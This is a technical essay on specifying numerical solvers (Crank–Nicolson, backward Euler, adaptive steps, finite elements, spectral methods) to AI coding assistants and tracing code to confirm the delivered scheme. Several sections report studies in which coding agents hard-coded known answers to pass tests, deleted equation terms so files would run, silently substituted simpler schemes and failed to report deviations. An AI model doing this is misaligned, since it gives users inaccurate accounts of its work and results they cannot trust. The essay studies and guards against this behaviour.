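Take the cooling rod again, and let it radiate heat along its length as well as conduct it. The diffusion term makes the problem stiff on a fine grid, and the radiation term, u⁴ in scaled units, makes it nonlinear, so every implicit step needs Newton's method. With F(u) for the whole right-hand side, a full request could look like this:

```
Equation    ∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x² − u⁴ on 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
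            u = 0 at both ends; u = sin(πx) at t = 0
Space       central differences, second order
Time        Crank–Nicolson, second order, on every term:
            uₙ₊₁ = uₙ + (h/2)·[F(uₙ) + F(uₙ₊₁)]
Step size   adaptive: compare one step of h with two of h/2
            err = (largest difference)/3
            accept the two half-steps if err ≤ 1e-6
            next h = 0.9·h·(1e-6/err)^(1/3)
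Newton      exact derivatives of F; start from uₙ
            stop when the largest residual is below 1e-9
            at most 10 iterations
Real run    1,000 cells, t = 0 to t = 1
On failure  if Newton does not converge, halve h and retry
            if h falls below 1e-9, stop and report t, h
            and the residual
            do not switch scheme, clip values or replace NaNs
```

The phrase "on every term" rules out the split in GPT-4o's reaction–diffusion program, which used Crank–Nicolson for diffusion and explicit Euler for the reaction. That split may well be the better design, but the user should get to choose it. The formula already implies the order, but the request should state it because a convergence study can measure it. The Newton lines matter because stopping the iteration too early changes the scheme, and any remaining error contaminates the estimate that controls the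 step.

A request for an "adaptive" solver is incomplete without a tolerance. Landers (2026), in *Solver Selection Guide*, ran a one-variable climate model with an adaptive explicit solver at two settings. With the defaults in SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, some runs briefly moved towards the wrong climate state before settling. This didn't happen with tighter tolerances. A program can therefore use exactly the solver the user named and still plot features that the equation doesn't have.

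The failure lines distinguish a retry, which keeps the scheme, from a fallback, which doesn't. Most serious codes retry by halving the step. Switching to explicit Euler is a fallback, and so is replacing NaNs with 0.5, as described in the last section.

When a library already has a suitable routine, the request gets much shorter:

```
solve_ivp(F, (0, 1), u0, method="BDF", rtol=1e-6, atol=1e-9, jac=J)
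If sol.success is False, raise an error with sol.message.
```

Nextjournal's *Why you shouldn't use Euler's method to solve ODEs* recommends library solvers over hand-written loops, partly because they take less code. The user still has to know how the solver works. SciPy's BDF solver varies its order between 1 and 5 and has its own Newton stopping rule, which the caller can't set. If the assistant leaves out `method`, SciPy uses RK45, which is explicit, so a call to `solve_ivp` doesn't by itself show that the program uses the requested scheme.

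Users who have no formula in mind can still name a family of methods. Rackauckas lists BDF, Rosenbrock and ESDIRK methods as the standard choices for stiff problems. BDF methods use several past values of the solution. ESDIRK methods are implicit Runge–Kutta schemes that solve for their stages one at a time. Rosenbrock methods do a fixed number of linear solves per step instead of iterating, so a request for one needs no Newton stopping rule.

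### What writing the list first achieves

None of the studies described here tests a request this detailed. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 tasks for MOOSE, an open-source finite-element platform. A MOOSE user declares the equation in an input file, in pieces that each add a known term, so a program can reconstruct the equation from the file without running the simulation.

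Song and colleagues compare that reconstruction with an explicit list of the equation's terms, boundary and initial conditions, coefficients and time scheme. The score is 1 minus the weighted share of items that don't match. Models either wrote the file directly from a description or wrote their own list of these items first. In a third version, a program also compared the finished file with the model's list and sent back the differences for correction.

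| Model | Straight from description | List first | List first, then comparison and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.756 | 0.769 | 0.802 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.599 | 0.668 | 0.782 |

Writing the list first helped Sonnet and DeepSeek modestly, but GPT-5.4's gain was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.17). For GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, most of the improvement came from the comparison. The list also lowered coefficient scores in all three models, from 0.737 to 0.435 for Sonnet, despite instructions to give exact values. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because Song and colleagues' checker failed to read a diffusivity as a number in one case they trace step by step.

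After a round of repair aimed only at getting the files to run, 74–83% of the cases ran. But 39–40% of all 220 cases ran and scored below 0.85, which means that they encoded something other than what the description asked for. The count of files that ran is generous, because it includes files that merely produced no error in the first two seconds. Feedback from the comparison reduced the share that ran but scored below 0.85 to 28–31%, which is still high.

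MooseBench reports time-scheme errors separately. Without a list, they occurred in 8% of cases for GPT-5.4, 10% for Sonnet, 13% for GPT-4.1-mini and 19% for DeepSeek. However, "time scheme" in this benchmark means only whether the simulation is time-dependent or steady, so a file with explicit Euler in place of backward Euler would pass. The list hardly helped even with this coarse distinction, as the time score rose slightly for Sonnet and fell for the other two. MooseBench supports writing down the equation and checking the code against it, but it is at best an analogy for doing the same with numerical schemes.

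It is more directly useful for the failure clause. When a block in the file referred to something undefined, models often fixed the error by deleting the block. Deleting the time-derivative term removes the error but turns a cooling problem into a steady-state one. In one elasticity task, the model deleted all the stress terms, and the score fell from 0.61 to 0.

Song and colleagues also told DeepSeek, on 20 coupled problems, to produce a minimal runnable stand-in wherever the full problem was difficult. The number of files that ran rose from 4 to 16, but for a task that called for temperature and carbon concentration in a two-dimensional steel part, the model returned only temperature, in one dimension. Telling a model to "just get it working" invites it to simplify a solver in the same way.

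### Agents drop instructions, especially unwelcome ones

A precise request helps only if the agent follows it. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 multi-turn coding tasks and judged them on 256 individual rules. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied.

The researchers realised that an agent may obey a rule only because it would have done the same anyway. For many of the rules, they ran tasks with the rule removed to see what models did by default, and they labelled the rest by hand. All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed the default, by an average of 5.81 percentage points. A request for an implicit solver probably opposes the default too, since models often used explicit Euler on Burgers' equation.

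Models broke 23.8% of the benchmark's demands and 20.8% of its prohibitions, so "do not use explicit Euler" is unlikely to work much better than "use Crank–Nicolson". Omissions of something a rule demanded made up 77.1% of all failures because the benchmark contained more demands than prohibitions. Including both a demand and a prohibition in a request takes almost no extra effort.

Where the instruction appears may matter too. In a smaller experiment with nine older models and four pairs of conflicting rules, the models tended to follow instructions in the system prompt, the project file or the user's message over those in tool and skill descriptions. A team that always wants implicit solvers can reasonably say so in the project file.

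These percentages depend heavily on the grader. A language model contributed to 86.8% of the verdicts, and when Huang and colleagues regraded a sample with a different model, the verdicts matched only 62.1% of the time. The gap between welcome and unwelcome rules is more reliable, since it also appeared for all 12 models among the rules that ordinary code could check. None of the rule families is about numerical methods.

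In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested longer lists of instructions by attaching an average of about eight requirements to each of 358 repository tasks. The requirements included which files to leave alone and which tests to run first. The best of 19 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.8 running in Cline, met 70.1% of the individual requirements but met every requirement on only 19.0% of the tasks. The second measure is harsh because it counts a missing line in a report the same as a broken interface. Adding the requirements barely changed how many tasks the agents completed, so a completed task is little evidence that the agent followed them.

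The benchmark's closest equivalent to a scheme request is a requirement to use a particular algorithm, such as binary search instead of linear search. Only 37 of the 2,836 requirements are of this type, and Zhu and colleagues don't report a separate result for them.

A language model sorted 20,726 failures by apparent cause. It attributed 38.2% to the agent not noticing the requirement, 21.9% to the agent giving it lower priority, 14.5% to partial compliance and 5.2% to a lack of ability. The lower-priority group is the one to worry about in numerical work. It would include an agent that understands "Crank–Nicolson with Newton", can't get the Newton loop to converge and delivers explicit Euler instead. When agents failed tasks that ranked one requirement above another, Zhu and colleagues similarly found that they took the most direct working fix and neglected the higher-ranked requirement.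 The cause labels are guesses made afterward from the requirement and the grader's reasons, so they don't show what the agent was doing internally.

The 38.2% figure is a reason for the person writing the request to put a short list in a visible place, and the 21.9% figure is a reason to state outright that the scheme matters more than a finished program. Neither remedy is reliable. Agents upheld the higher-ranking requirement in only 64.0% of the cases where Zhu and colleagues explicitly ranked the requirements.

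### The step stability allows and the step accuracy needs

An agent's choice to return explicit Euler is sometimes defensible, depending on the largest step at which the explicit scheme is stable and the largest step that gives an accurate enough answer.

Without the radiation term, the rod obeys the plain heat equation with diffusivity α = 1 on [0, 1] up to t = 1. Explicit Euler's stability limit, h ≤ Δx²/2, again requires about 20,000 steps with 100 cells and about 2 million with 1,000 cells.

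To find the step that accuracy needs, start from the shape sin(πx), which decays at the rate λ = −π². One backward Euler step has a relative error of about z²/2 with z = hλ. Over 1/h steps this adds up to λ²h/2, or roughly 49h. For Crank–Nicolson the same calculation gives |λ|³h²/12, or roughly 80h². Setting each to 1% gives the step counts:

| | 100 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler, at its stability limit | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
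| Backward Euler, 1% error at t = 1 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Crank–Nicolson, 1% error at t = 1 | 90 | 90 |

With 100 cells, explicit Euler needs only four times as many steps for stability as backward Euler needs for accuracy. Each explicit step takes less computation, and the smaller steps reduce the time error to about 0.24%, so a user who asked for backward Euler loses nothing important. Explicit Euler takes more than 200 times as many steps as Crank–Nicolson, but 20,000 updates of 100 numbers run in about a second or less, so even a user who asked for Crank–Nicolson may not mind.

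With 1,000 cells, the ratio to backward Euler is 400. A compiled program can still handle this in one dimension. On a square plate with 1,000 cells per side, the stability limit halves again, and explicit Euler needs 4 million steps on a million points. At that size, the request for an implicit solver is clearly justified. SciML's *Numerical Methods for Stiff ODEs and Differential-Algebraic Equations* explains that, in stiff problems generally, the fast process has such steep derivatives that an explicit step of reasonable size overshoots the slow solution. Nextjournal reports timing differences of more than a thousandfold for stiff ODEs.

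The step size required for accuracy also depends on what the user needs from the result. The table uses an error limit of 1% of the temperature at t = 1, when almost all the heat has gone. If an error of 1% of the *starting* temperature is good enough, backward Euler needs only about 180 steps, and explicit Euler looks worse by comparison.

If only the final steady state matters, the choice of scheme may not affect the answer. Landers ran the climate model with explicit Euler at a fixed step of one year and got an equilibrium of 288.1313 K, which matched the result from the adaptive solver with tight tolerances to four decimals. Explicit Euler stops changing exactly where f = 0, which is the true equilibrium, so the steady state doesn't depend on the step size as long as the step is stable.

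As a rule of thumb, an explicit scheme is faster than an implicit one if the step size that accuracy needs, divided by the step size that stability allows, is smaller than the computing time of an implicit step divided by that of an explicit step. The computing-time ratio is small for a rod, which gives a tridiagonal system, but it can be very large in three dimensions. Rackauckas (2020) remarks in *Solving Stiff Ordinary Differential Equations* that the implicit solver almost always takes up all the time in large parallel simulations.

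### Problems where implicit solvers do worse

Saving computation is one argument for an explicit scheme, and avoiding unwanted damping is another. Rackauckas (2025), in *Implicit ODE Solvers Are Not Universally More Robust than Explicit ODE Solvers*, challenges the common advice to switch to an implicit method whenever a problem looks hard. Many implicit methods are stable because they damp the solution. This damping is useful for a fast transient that should die out, but harmful when the true solution oscillates forever.

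His example is a pure rotation:

u₁' = 500u₂
u₂' = −500u₁

The exact solution goes around a circle about 80 times in one unit of time. An adaptive explicit Runge–Kutta solver stayed close to the circle, with a slow drift in energy. The solution from a widely used BDF solver spiralled in to zero. The same happened in several engineering tools that use implicit solvers by default, and Rackauckas observes that in a simulation run this way, the Earth would soon fall into the Sun.

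The growth factors from the first section show how large the effect can be. With h = 0.001, z is 0.5i, and after 1,000 steps the radius of the circle, which should still be 1, comes out as follows:

| Scheme | Radius after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 3 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Backward Euler | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| Crank–Nicolson | 1 |
| RK4 | 0.90 |

The argument supports RK4 and its relatives, not the crude loop that assistants tend to deliver. Backward Euler and explicit Euler both give useless answers on this problem, so an agent gains nothing by replacing the first with the second. Crank–Nicolson is implicit and doesn't damp at all, which is why Rackauckas recommends it (as the trapezoidal method) for mildly stiff problems with real oscillations, such as some electrical circuits. It often isn't stable enough for very stiff nonlinear problems. On this problem it gets the radius right, but by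 the end the point is about 10 radians behind, compared with about 0.24 for RK4.

Rackauckas extends the argument to fluids carried along by a flow, where he says damping makes fluid disappear. That seems too strong, because backward Euler conserves the total amount of fluid if the spatial formula does. The practical advice still holds, because damping flattens the wave and so gives the wrong profile.

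He also points out that high-order schemes rely on f having several smooth derivatives. Where f has kinks, a low-order scheme can be more efficient, and even backward Euler can be useful.

Switching events in a model can justify giving up adaptive steps. Landers describes an ice age model that switches between a regime for growing ice and one for melting when ice volume and sunlight cross set thresholds. The code checks the thresholds inside the function that computes the derivative. An adaptive solver calls that function at trial points within a step and may then reject the step, but the model may already have switched. Landers reports that the adaptive solver either fails or produces a qualitatively wrong record, and Landers therefore requires fixed steps.

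Fixed steps introduce their own error, because a long step can jump over a crossing. Over two million simulated years, explicit Euler produced 20 deglaciations with steps of 2,000 or 4,000 years, 19 with 6,500 and 18 with 10,000. Landers attributes the advantage of fixed-step schemes to evaluating the derivative once per step. Euler does this, but RK4, which the guide also recommends, evaluates it four times. The underlying problem is that the derivative function keeps state between calls. Adaptive steps work again if the author moves the switch out of that function and uses a solver that locates each crossing, stops there and restarts. An assistant that proposes fixed steps for such a model may be right about the code as it stands, but it should also tell the user about this alternative.

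### What a notice of deviation must contain

In all of these cases the decision belongs to the user, who can only make it with the relevant numbers. "I simplified the time integration for robustness" gives the user nothing to decide with. Suppose Newton's method keeps failing on the radiating rod. A useful notice would look more like this (the values are invented):

```
Requested   Crank–Nicolson, adaptive, tolerance 1e-6
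Delivered   explicit Euler, fixed h = 4e-7, for the whole run
Where       function step() in rod.py
Reason      Newton stalled at t = 0.003 with h = 1e-9,
            residual 2e-4 after 10 iterations
Limits      unstable above h = 5e-7 with 1,000 cells;
            twice the cells means a quarter of the step
Effect      2.5 million steps to t = 1; first order in time;
            no error estimate
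Not done    no comparison with a smaller step
To restore  find the error in the derivative of the u⁴ term
```

The first two lines have to name both schemes, since a user who reads only "explicit Euler" may not remember asking for anything else. The words "for the whole run" are needed because a fallback might apply to only a few steps. The reason should be a symptom that someone else can reproduce. Here it also suggests that the deviation is unnecessary, because Newton's method should have no trouble with so small a step and the likely cause is a bug. The limits show what will break when the grid changes, and they are the information most likely to be lost when a colleague reuses the program a year later.

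Under the request at the start of this section, the assistant should send this notice instead of a finished program and wait for an answer. A user who would rather have a simpler version than none can allow one in a separate file whose name includes the scheme used.

The assistant may not disclose that it substituted a simpler scheme. Zhu and colleagues scored agents on ten categories of requirement, and the agents did worst on reporting, where they met 41.0% of the requirements. It is therefore sensible to ask that the program print the name of the scheme, the step sizes it used and any fallback at the end of every run. The assistant can get those lines wrong too, but they stay with the output after the chat is gone, and a reader can check them against the code.

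## How to recognise the delivered scheme in the code

The name of a scheme may appear in function names, comments and plot titles, but these don't affect the computed values. A reader can find out which scheme produced a curve by starting from the array that the program plots or saves and working back to the line that filled it. Reading from the top is riskier, because the reader may first find a well-written `backward_euler_step` whose result is never plotted.

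Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, traced programs backwards in this way. They gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.2, 290 PDE tasks five times each, with a guide that prescribed a finite-difference solver. For most tasks, the researchers had computed the problem data from a chosen solution, so an agent could work out the formula for the answer. Of the 1,162 programs that passed, 120 evaluated that formula directly. Five more ran a solver but returned the formula's values anyway. One of these called a linear solver on a system with a single equation, so a search of its code for "solve" would have found a match.

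When the prompt forbade the shortcut, every passing program solved the equation, but not necessarily with the prescribed scheme. Linghu and Wang counted a solver as genuine even if it departed from the prescribed formulas.

Qiu and colleagues describe a similar case from their physics benchmark. The task required a method that sweeps back and forth along a chain of quantum particles. The agent's sweep function only repeated the warm-up phase, and its plotting scripts drew exponential curves with hard-coded decay constants instead of using the simulation.

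Tracing works well on short programs and badly on complicated ones. Two experts who labelled 250 of Linghu and Wang's programs agreed on 96% of them. On 90 programs with complicated data flow, they agreed that 42 weren't real solvers and disagreed about 47 others. When run on altered problems, all 90 computed their answers, including the 42 the experts had rejected. Most time-stepping loops are short enough to read, but when the data flow is too hard to follow, testing the program is safer than trusting an impression.

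Researchers haven't counted how often models write the forms below, so they are things to look for and not a list of known habits.

### What a real implicit step contains

The lecture notes *Backward Euler method and solution of nonlinear equations* call the unknown next state u and define

F(u) = u − yₙ − h·f(tₙ₊₁, u)

A backward Euler step finds the u for which F(u) = 0. With Newton's method, the code looks roughly like this:

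```
u = y.copy()
for _ in range(10):
    F = u - y - h * f(t + h, u)
    if norm(F) < 1e-9:
        break
    u -= np.linalg.solve(I - h * jac(t + h, u), F)
else:
    raise RuntimeError("Newton did not converge")
y = u
```

For a linear equation, the loop reduces to one solve with the matrix I − hA. In Cheng and colleagues' test on Burgers' equation, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Crank–Nicolson for diffusion and called SciPy's `solve_banded` and `spsolve`. DeepSeek-R1 factorised the matrix once with `splu` and reused the factors, so the only sign of the implicit scheme inside its time loop would be a call such as `lu.solve(b)`.

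These calls are good signs of an implicit scheme, but a solve is an implicit step only if its matrix contains the time step h.

### Backward Euler with a guess in place of the solve

A program can keep backward Euler's formula and put a guess where the unknown belongs:

```
def backward_euler_step(f, t, y, h):
    guess = y + h * f(t, y)          # explicit Euler
    return y + h * f(t + h, guess)
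```

This evaluates f at the new time, as backward Euler should, and a reader skimming for `t + h` will be satisfied. But both lines use only known values, so the scheme is explicit. On y' = λy, with z = hλ, the guess is (1 + z)·yₙ and the second line gives

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + z(1 + z)·yₙ = (1 + z + z²)·yₙ

So R(z) = 1 + z + z². For real z, R(z) is at least 3/4, so we only need to check the upper bound. The condition R(z) ≤ 1 simplifies to z(1 + z) ≤ 0, which holds when −1 ≤ z ≤ 0.

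Explicit Euler is stable down to −2, so the imitation has half its stable range. The imitation also evaluates f twice per step, so on a stiff problem it needs four times as many evaluations as the explicit Euler loop the user was trying to avoid. On the cooling rod with 100 cells, it needs 40,000 steps per unit of time, while explicit Euler needs 20,000.

Repeating the correction looks like an obvious improvement:

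```
u = y + h * f(t, y)
for _ in range(k):
    u = y + h * f(t + h, u)
```

Each pass turns the current growth factor R into 1 + z·R. After k passes, the result is

R(z) = 1 + z + z² + … + z^(k+1) = (1 − z^(k+2))/(1 − z)

University of Washington's *Stability region for a simple Predictor-Corrector method* (2019), a course notebook, derives this sum and plots where it is stable. As k grows, the sum approaches backward Euler's 1/(1 − z), but only if |z| is below 1. Beyond that, every extra pass moves the answer further away:

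| Correction passes | Stable for real z down to | Growth factor at z = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (explicit Euler) | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | about −1.35 | −5 |
| 3 | −1 | 11 |
| 10 | about −1.10 | −1,365 |
| equation solved exactly | no limit | 1/3 |

With an odd number of passes, the stable range always stops at −1. It extends slightly further when the number is even, but the excess shrinks as the passes increase. This difference appears as a scalloped edge in the notebook's plots. *Stiff-Initial Value Systems*, from the NPTEL lecture series, states more generally that an implicit formula loses its own stability when the program corrects it a fixed number of times.

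With a convergence test added, the loop solves the backward Euler equation whenever it converges. However, it converges only for |z| < 1, so the step must stay below 1/|λ|, and the loop is still not useful for stiff problems. People also write loops like this. The MATLAB program *backward_euler_fixed_test* (2025) uses one to apply backward Euler to a stiff ODE, and its log records a normal end of execution. Newton's method has no such limit on a linear problem, since it divides by 1 − z and reaches yₙ/(1 − z) in one iteration from any starting guess.

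The version with a single guess also appears in teaching material. A worked homework solution from Complexity Explorer, a site of online courses, introduces backward Euler as an implicit solver but then takes an explicit Euler step, evaluates the slope at the resulting point and uses that slope to advance from the old point. The problem is a frictionless oscillator, x'' = −4x, starting at position −1 and velocity −2. After five steps of 0.1, the worked solution gives position −1.2451 and velocity 0.6136, the values that 1 + z + z² produces. Solving the implicit equation gives −1.2562 and 0.5134.

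The homework's own check is to compare two curves and see that explicit Euler spirals outwards while backward Euler spirals inwards. This doesn't catch the imitation, which also spirals inwards because |1 + z + z²| is below 1 for imaginary z of size less than 1. Models learn from public code and could easily pick up this pattern, though none of the studies of model-written solvers reports it.

### Crank–Nicolson that is really Heun's method

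The same shortcut applied to Crank–Nicolson produces a perfectly respectable scheme with the wrong name:

```
def crank_nicolson_step(f, t, y, h):
    guess = y + h * f(t, y)
    return y + h/2 * (f(t, y) + f(t + h, guess))
```

This is Heun's method, which *Predictor-Corrector Methods* (2025) calls the explicit trapezoid method and describes as an Euler prediction followed by an approximate trapezoid correction. Its growth factor is

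R(z) = 1 + z/2 + (z/2)(1 + z) = 1 + z + z²/2

which is stable for −2 ≤ z ≤ 0, the same range as explicit Euler. Further passes don't move the limit at all. The iteration now multiplies its error by z/2 each time, so it stops converging at |z| = 2.

Heun's method and Crank–Nicolson are both second-order, so a user who measures the order of accuracy will get the expected 2 and may not check further. The two methods behave differently on oscillations as well as on stiff problems. For imaginary z = iy, Heun's method has |R|² = 1 + y⁴/4. On the rotation from the last section, where Crank–Nicolson kept the radius at 1, Heun's method ends with a radius of about 2,300. With a step ten times smaller, the radius after 10,000 steps, which cover the same time, would be about 1.01, and the growth would be hard to see in a plot.

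### An error estimate that never rejects a step

Many programs that people call adaptive do change their step size. The question is what happens to a bad step:

```
while t < t_end:
    y_low, y_high = embedded_pair(f, t, y, h)
    err = norm(y_high - y_low)
    t, y = t + h, y_high
    h = 0.9 * h * (tol / err)**(1/3)
```

The fourth line advances the solution without first comparing `err` with `tol`. A large error shortens the next step, but the program keeps the step that caused it.

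Suppose this loop solves y' = −100y from y = 1, with a first step of 0.1, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and the second- and third-order pair from the WIAS notes. Then z is −10, the third-order formula gives −126 and the second-order one gives 41, so the estimated error is 167. Proper step control would discard both values and retry with a step of about 0.00016. This loop stores −126, where the true solution is 0.00005, and only then cuts the step. After that it follows the equation accurately, and by t = 0.2 the value has decayed to about −0.006, so a plot that begins there looks correct. In an undamped oscillator, an error like this would not decay and would affect the whole run.

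The cure is one condition:

```
    if err <= tol:
        t, y = t + h, y_high
```

Debian's *rk.py*, a copy of SciPy's Runge–Kutta code, shows how a production solver adapts its step. It divides the error by a scale built from the absolute and relative tolerances, accepts the step only if the result is below 1, and otherwise shrinks the step and repeats the calculation. If every pass through the loop advances `t`, the program isn't controlling its error. This test also catches the solvers described earlier, which compute a step from a stability formula but are labelled adaptive.

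The name "RK45" doesn't show whether a solver adapts its step size. Many people associate it with adaptive steps, but it strictly refers to a pair of orders. The documentation for Scilab, a free program similar to MATLAB, describes its *Runge-Kutta 4(5)* solver as a fixed-step method and gives predictable computing time as the reason. In OpenSCvx, a trajectory-optimisation library, *runge_kutta* describes a function `rk45_step` that takes one step of a given size and returns the fourth-order result. An assistant that calls such a function in a plain loop has delivered a fixed-step solver, even though the function's name suggests an adaptive one.

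### Fallbacks inside an exception handler

```
try:
    y = newton_step(f, jac, t, y, h)
except ConvergenceError:
    y = y + h * f(t, y)
```

The fallback mentioned in the first section takes an explicit step when Newton's method fails. This tends to happen when the step size h is large and the solution is changing fast, which is also when an explicit step causes the largest errors.

With z = −50, one explicit Euler step multiplies the fast component by −49. If the next step is backward Euler, it multiplies the component by 1/51, for a combined factor of −0.96, so an isolated fallback does no lasting harm to stability. The combined factor is (1 + z)/(1 − z), the same as for one Crank–Nicolson step of length 2h. Two fallbacks in a row multiply the component by 2,401, and five in a row by about 280 million. Whether the fallbacks visibly affect the curve depends on how the failures cluster,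 so the handler needs a counter to record them.

Code can also depart from the requested scheme silently, without an exception handler. If a Newton loop runs ten times and lacks the `else` branch in the genuine example above, the code uses the last value even if the loop has not converged, and the result does not belong to any named scheme. SciPy's root-finder `fsolve` normally issues a warning and returns its last value when it fails, so an `except` clause around it may never run, and the code then uses the unconverged value in the same way.

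No study shows a model writing this handler in a differential-equation solver. Qiu and colleagues saw agents make the equivalent decision earlier, while writing the program. In the quantum-chain task, agents that couldn't debug the iterative solver frequently replaced the requested method with brute-force diagonalisation, which works for very short chains but quickly becomes impossible as they get longer.

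### The library call that kept its default

```
# implicit integration of stiff kinetics
sol = solve_ivp(rhs, (0, 100), y0, jac=J)
```

The comment describes an implicit solver, and the call uses `jac` to pass the derivatives that such a solver would need. But the call doesn't set `method`, so SciPy runs RK45, which is explicit and ignores `jac`. SciPy warns that the argument has no effect, but the warning is easy to miss in a long log.

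SciPy's documentation recommends the explicit methods `RK23`, `RK45` and `DOP853` for non-stiff problems and the implicit methods `Radau` and `BDF` for stiff ones. `LSODA` switches between a non-stiff and a stiff method while it runs, so the call alone doesn't show which one produced the curve. The returned object's `njev` and `nlu` fields count Jacobian evaluations and matrix factorisations, and both are zero after a run with `RK45`.

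The tolerances deserve the same check. The page for SciPy's *RK45* gives their defaults as 0.001 relative and 0.000001 absolute.

Leaving out `method` is a substitution only if the user asked for a solver other than the default. SciPy itself advises people who are unsure to try RK45 first and to suspect stiffness if it takes unusually many iterations, diverges or fails. Naming the method in the call helps readers even when it is the default. In *SciML Agents*, Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write example problems with solutions and a reason for each choice of solver. The example printed in the paper, a discharging capacitor, passes `method='RK45'` and explains that the equation isn't stiff, so readers can check both the choice and the reason for it.

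### Finite elements with no elements

Here is a class whose name and contents have little to do with each other:

```
class FiniteElementSolver:
    def step(self, u, h):
        d2u = (u[2:] - 2*u[1:-1] + u[:-2]) / self.dx**2
        u[1:-1] += h * d2u
        return u
```

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of model-written finite-element code, lists what an implementation has to treat consistently: element formulations, material behaviour, boundary conditions and solution algorithms. This class has a grid and a difference formula. There's no list of elements, no integral and no assembly, the loop that adds each element's small matrix into the large one. In one dimension, assembly can be as short as this:

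```
for e in range(n):
    K[e:e+2, e:e+2] += k[e]/dx[e] * np.array([[1, -1], [-1, 1]])
```

Here `k[e]` is the conductivity of an element and `dx[e]` its length.

Both versions may nevertheless give the same answer on the test that people try first. For −u'' = g with straight-line elements, each basis function φᵢ is a hat that rises from 0 to 1 over one element and falls back over the next. The weak form asks that ∫u'φᵢ' dx = ∫gφᵢ dx for every i. On a uniform mesh, the slopes are 1/Δx and −1/Δx. A hat's integral with itself is then 2·Δx·(1/Δx²) = 2/Δx, and its integral with either neighbour is −1/Δx. The two methods therefore produce these equations, for constant g:

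```
Finite elements      (−uᵢ₋₁ + 2uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁)/Δx  = g·Δx
Finite differences   (−uᵢ₋₁ + 2uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁)/Δx² = g
```

The two systems of equations differ only by a factor of Δx on both sides, so they have the same solution. With g = 1 and u = 0 at both ends, both give the exact values x(1 − x)/2 at the grid points. You therefore can't tell from an exact result on this problem which method the code uses.

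Something similar happened by accident in Linghu and Wang's work. In a set of tasks with no known formula for the answer, 24 of 128 programs matched the hidden reference to within 10⁻¹⁰. The agents hadn't seen the reference, but they had built a system of equations equivalent to the one the researchers used.

A test on a rod made of two materials can expose the crude stencil. If the left half has conductivity 1, the right half has conductivity 100, and the ends are held at temperatures 0 and 1, the steady-state temperature at the middle is 100/101, or about 0.990, because the same heat flows through both halves. The assembly loop gives that value. A program that multiplies the stencil by the local conductivity, `k[i] * d2u[i]`, gives 0.5, because k cancels when the product is set to zero. A careful finite-difference program, which computes the heat flow between neighbouring points, also gives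 0.990, so passing the test does not show that the method is finite elements. Confirming that requires finding the assembly in the code, or the library call that performs it.

Genuine finite elements can still come with an unrequested time scheme. With K as above and M for the matrix of integrals ∫φᵢφⱼ dx, these two lines look like siblings:

```
u = u - h * spsolve(M, K @ u)       # explicit Euler
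u = spsolve(M + h*K, M @ u)         # backward Euler
```

In finite element code for the heat equation, forward Euler with a consistent mass matrix and backward Euler both solve a linear system at every step, but only backward Euler has the time step h in the matrix. This form of forward Euler also has a stricter stability limit than the ordinary explicit finite difference loop. For linear elements in one dimension with conductivity 1, the limit is Δx²/6, a third of the finite difference limit.

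The material law is also worth checking. Linghu and Wang cite a finite-element study in which a generated program replaced plane stress, the assumption for thin plates, with plane strain, the assumption for long bodies. The plotted solution was indistinguishable from the reference, and only a comparison of the two programs revealed the substitution.

### Spectral solvers that take local differences

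A Fourier transform in the code doesn't make a solver spectral. What counts is what the program does to the coefficients before it transforms back:

```
# labelled "pseudo-spectral derivative"
u_hat = np.fft.fft(u)
u     = np.fft.ifft(u_hat).real
dudx  = (np.roll(u, -1) - np.roll(u, 1)) / (2*dx)

# an actual Fourier derivative
k     = 2*np.pi*np.fft.fftfreq(n, d=dx)
dudx  = np.fft.ifft(1j*k*np.fft.fft(u)).real
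```

The first version transforms u, immediately transforms it back, and then takes a central difference. Calls to `np.gradient` or `np.diff` in a solver labelled spectral are equally suspicious.

A difference formula is harder to spot when it is written in Fourier space. A central difference multiplies each wave by i·sin(kΔx)/Δx, where the exact derivative multiplies it by ik. Replacing `k` with `np.sin(k*dx)/dx` in the last line therefore gives a second-order finite difference, even though the code still uses Fourier transforms. For a wave that spans eight grid points, the ratio of the two multipliers is sin(π/4)/(π/4), or 0.90, so the derivative is 10% too small. The Fourier derivative of the same wave is correct up to rounding.

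Some programs deliberately use Fourier transforms to solve finite-difference equations, which is very fast on periodic grids. Many good Poisson solvers work this way. They are still finite-difference solvers, which is fine unless the user asked for spectral accuracy.

Chebyshev methods for non-periodic problems often contain no transform, so the lack of one doesn't show that the code uses a different scheme. They usually have a differentiation matrix in which nearly every entry is nonzero, and grid points that cluster near the ends of the interval, as in `np.cos(np.pi*np.arange(n+1)/n)`. A "Chebyshev" solver with points from `np.linspace` and a tridiagonal matrix is almost certainly using finite differences.

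### One weak line at the boundary

The formulas in the middle of the grid can be exactly what the user requested while the accuracy leaks away at the edge. Take a rod with an insulated left end, where the slope must be zero:

```
A[1:-1]: (-u[i-1] + 2*u[i] - u[i+1]) / dx**2 = g   # second order
A[0]:    u[0] = u[1]                               # first order
```

The last line sets two neighbouring values equal, which makes the slope zero halfway between the two points instead of at the end. This makes the whole solver first-order, and the error spreads along the rod. With g = 1 and the right end held at 0, the true solution is (1 − x²)/2. The interior formula is exact for a quadratic, so all the error comes from the last line. The program's solution is too low by (Δx/2)(1 − x). At the insulated end, where the true value is 0.5, that is 0.05 with 10 cells and 0.005 with 100.

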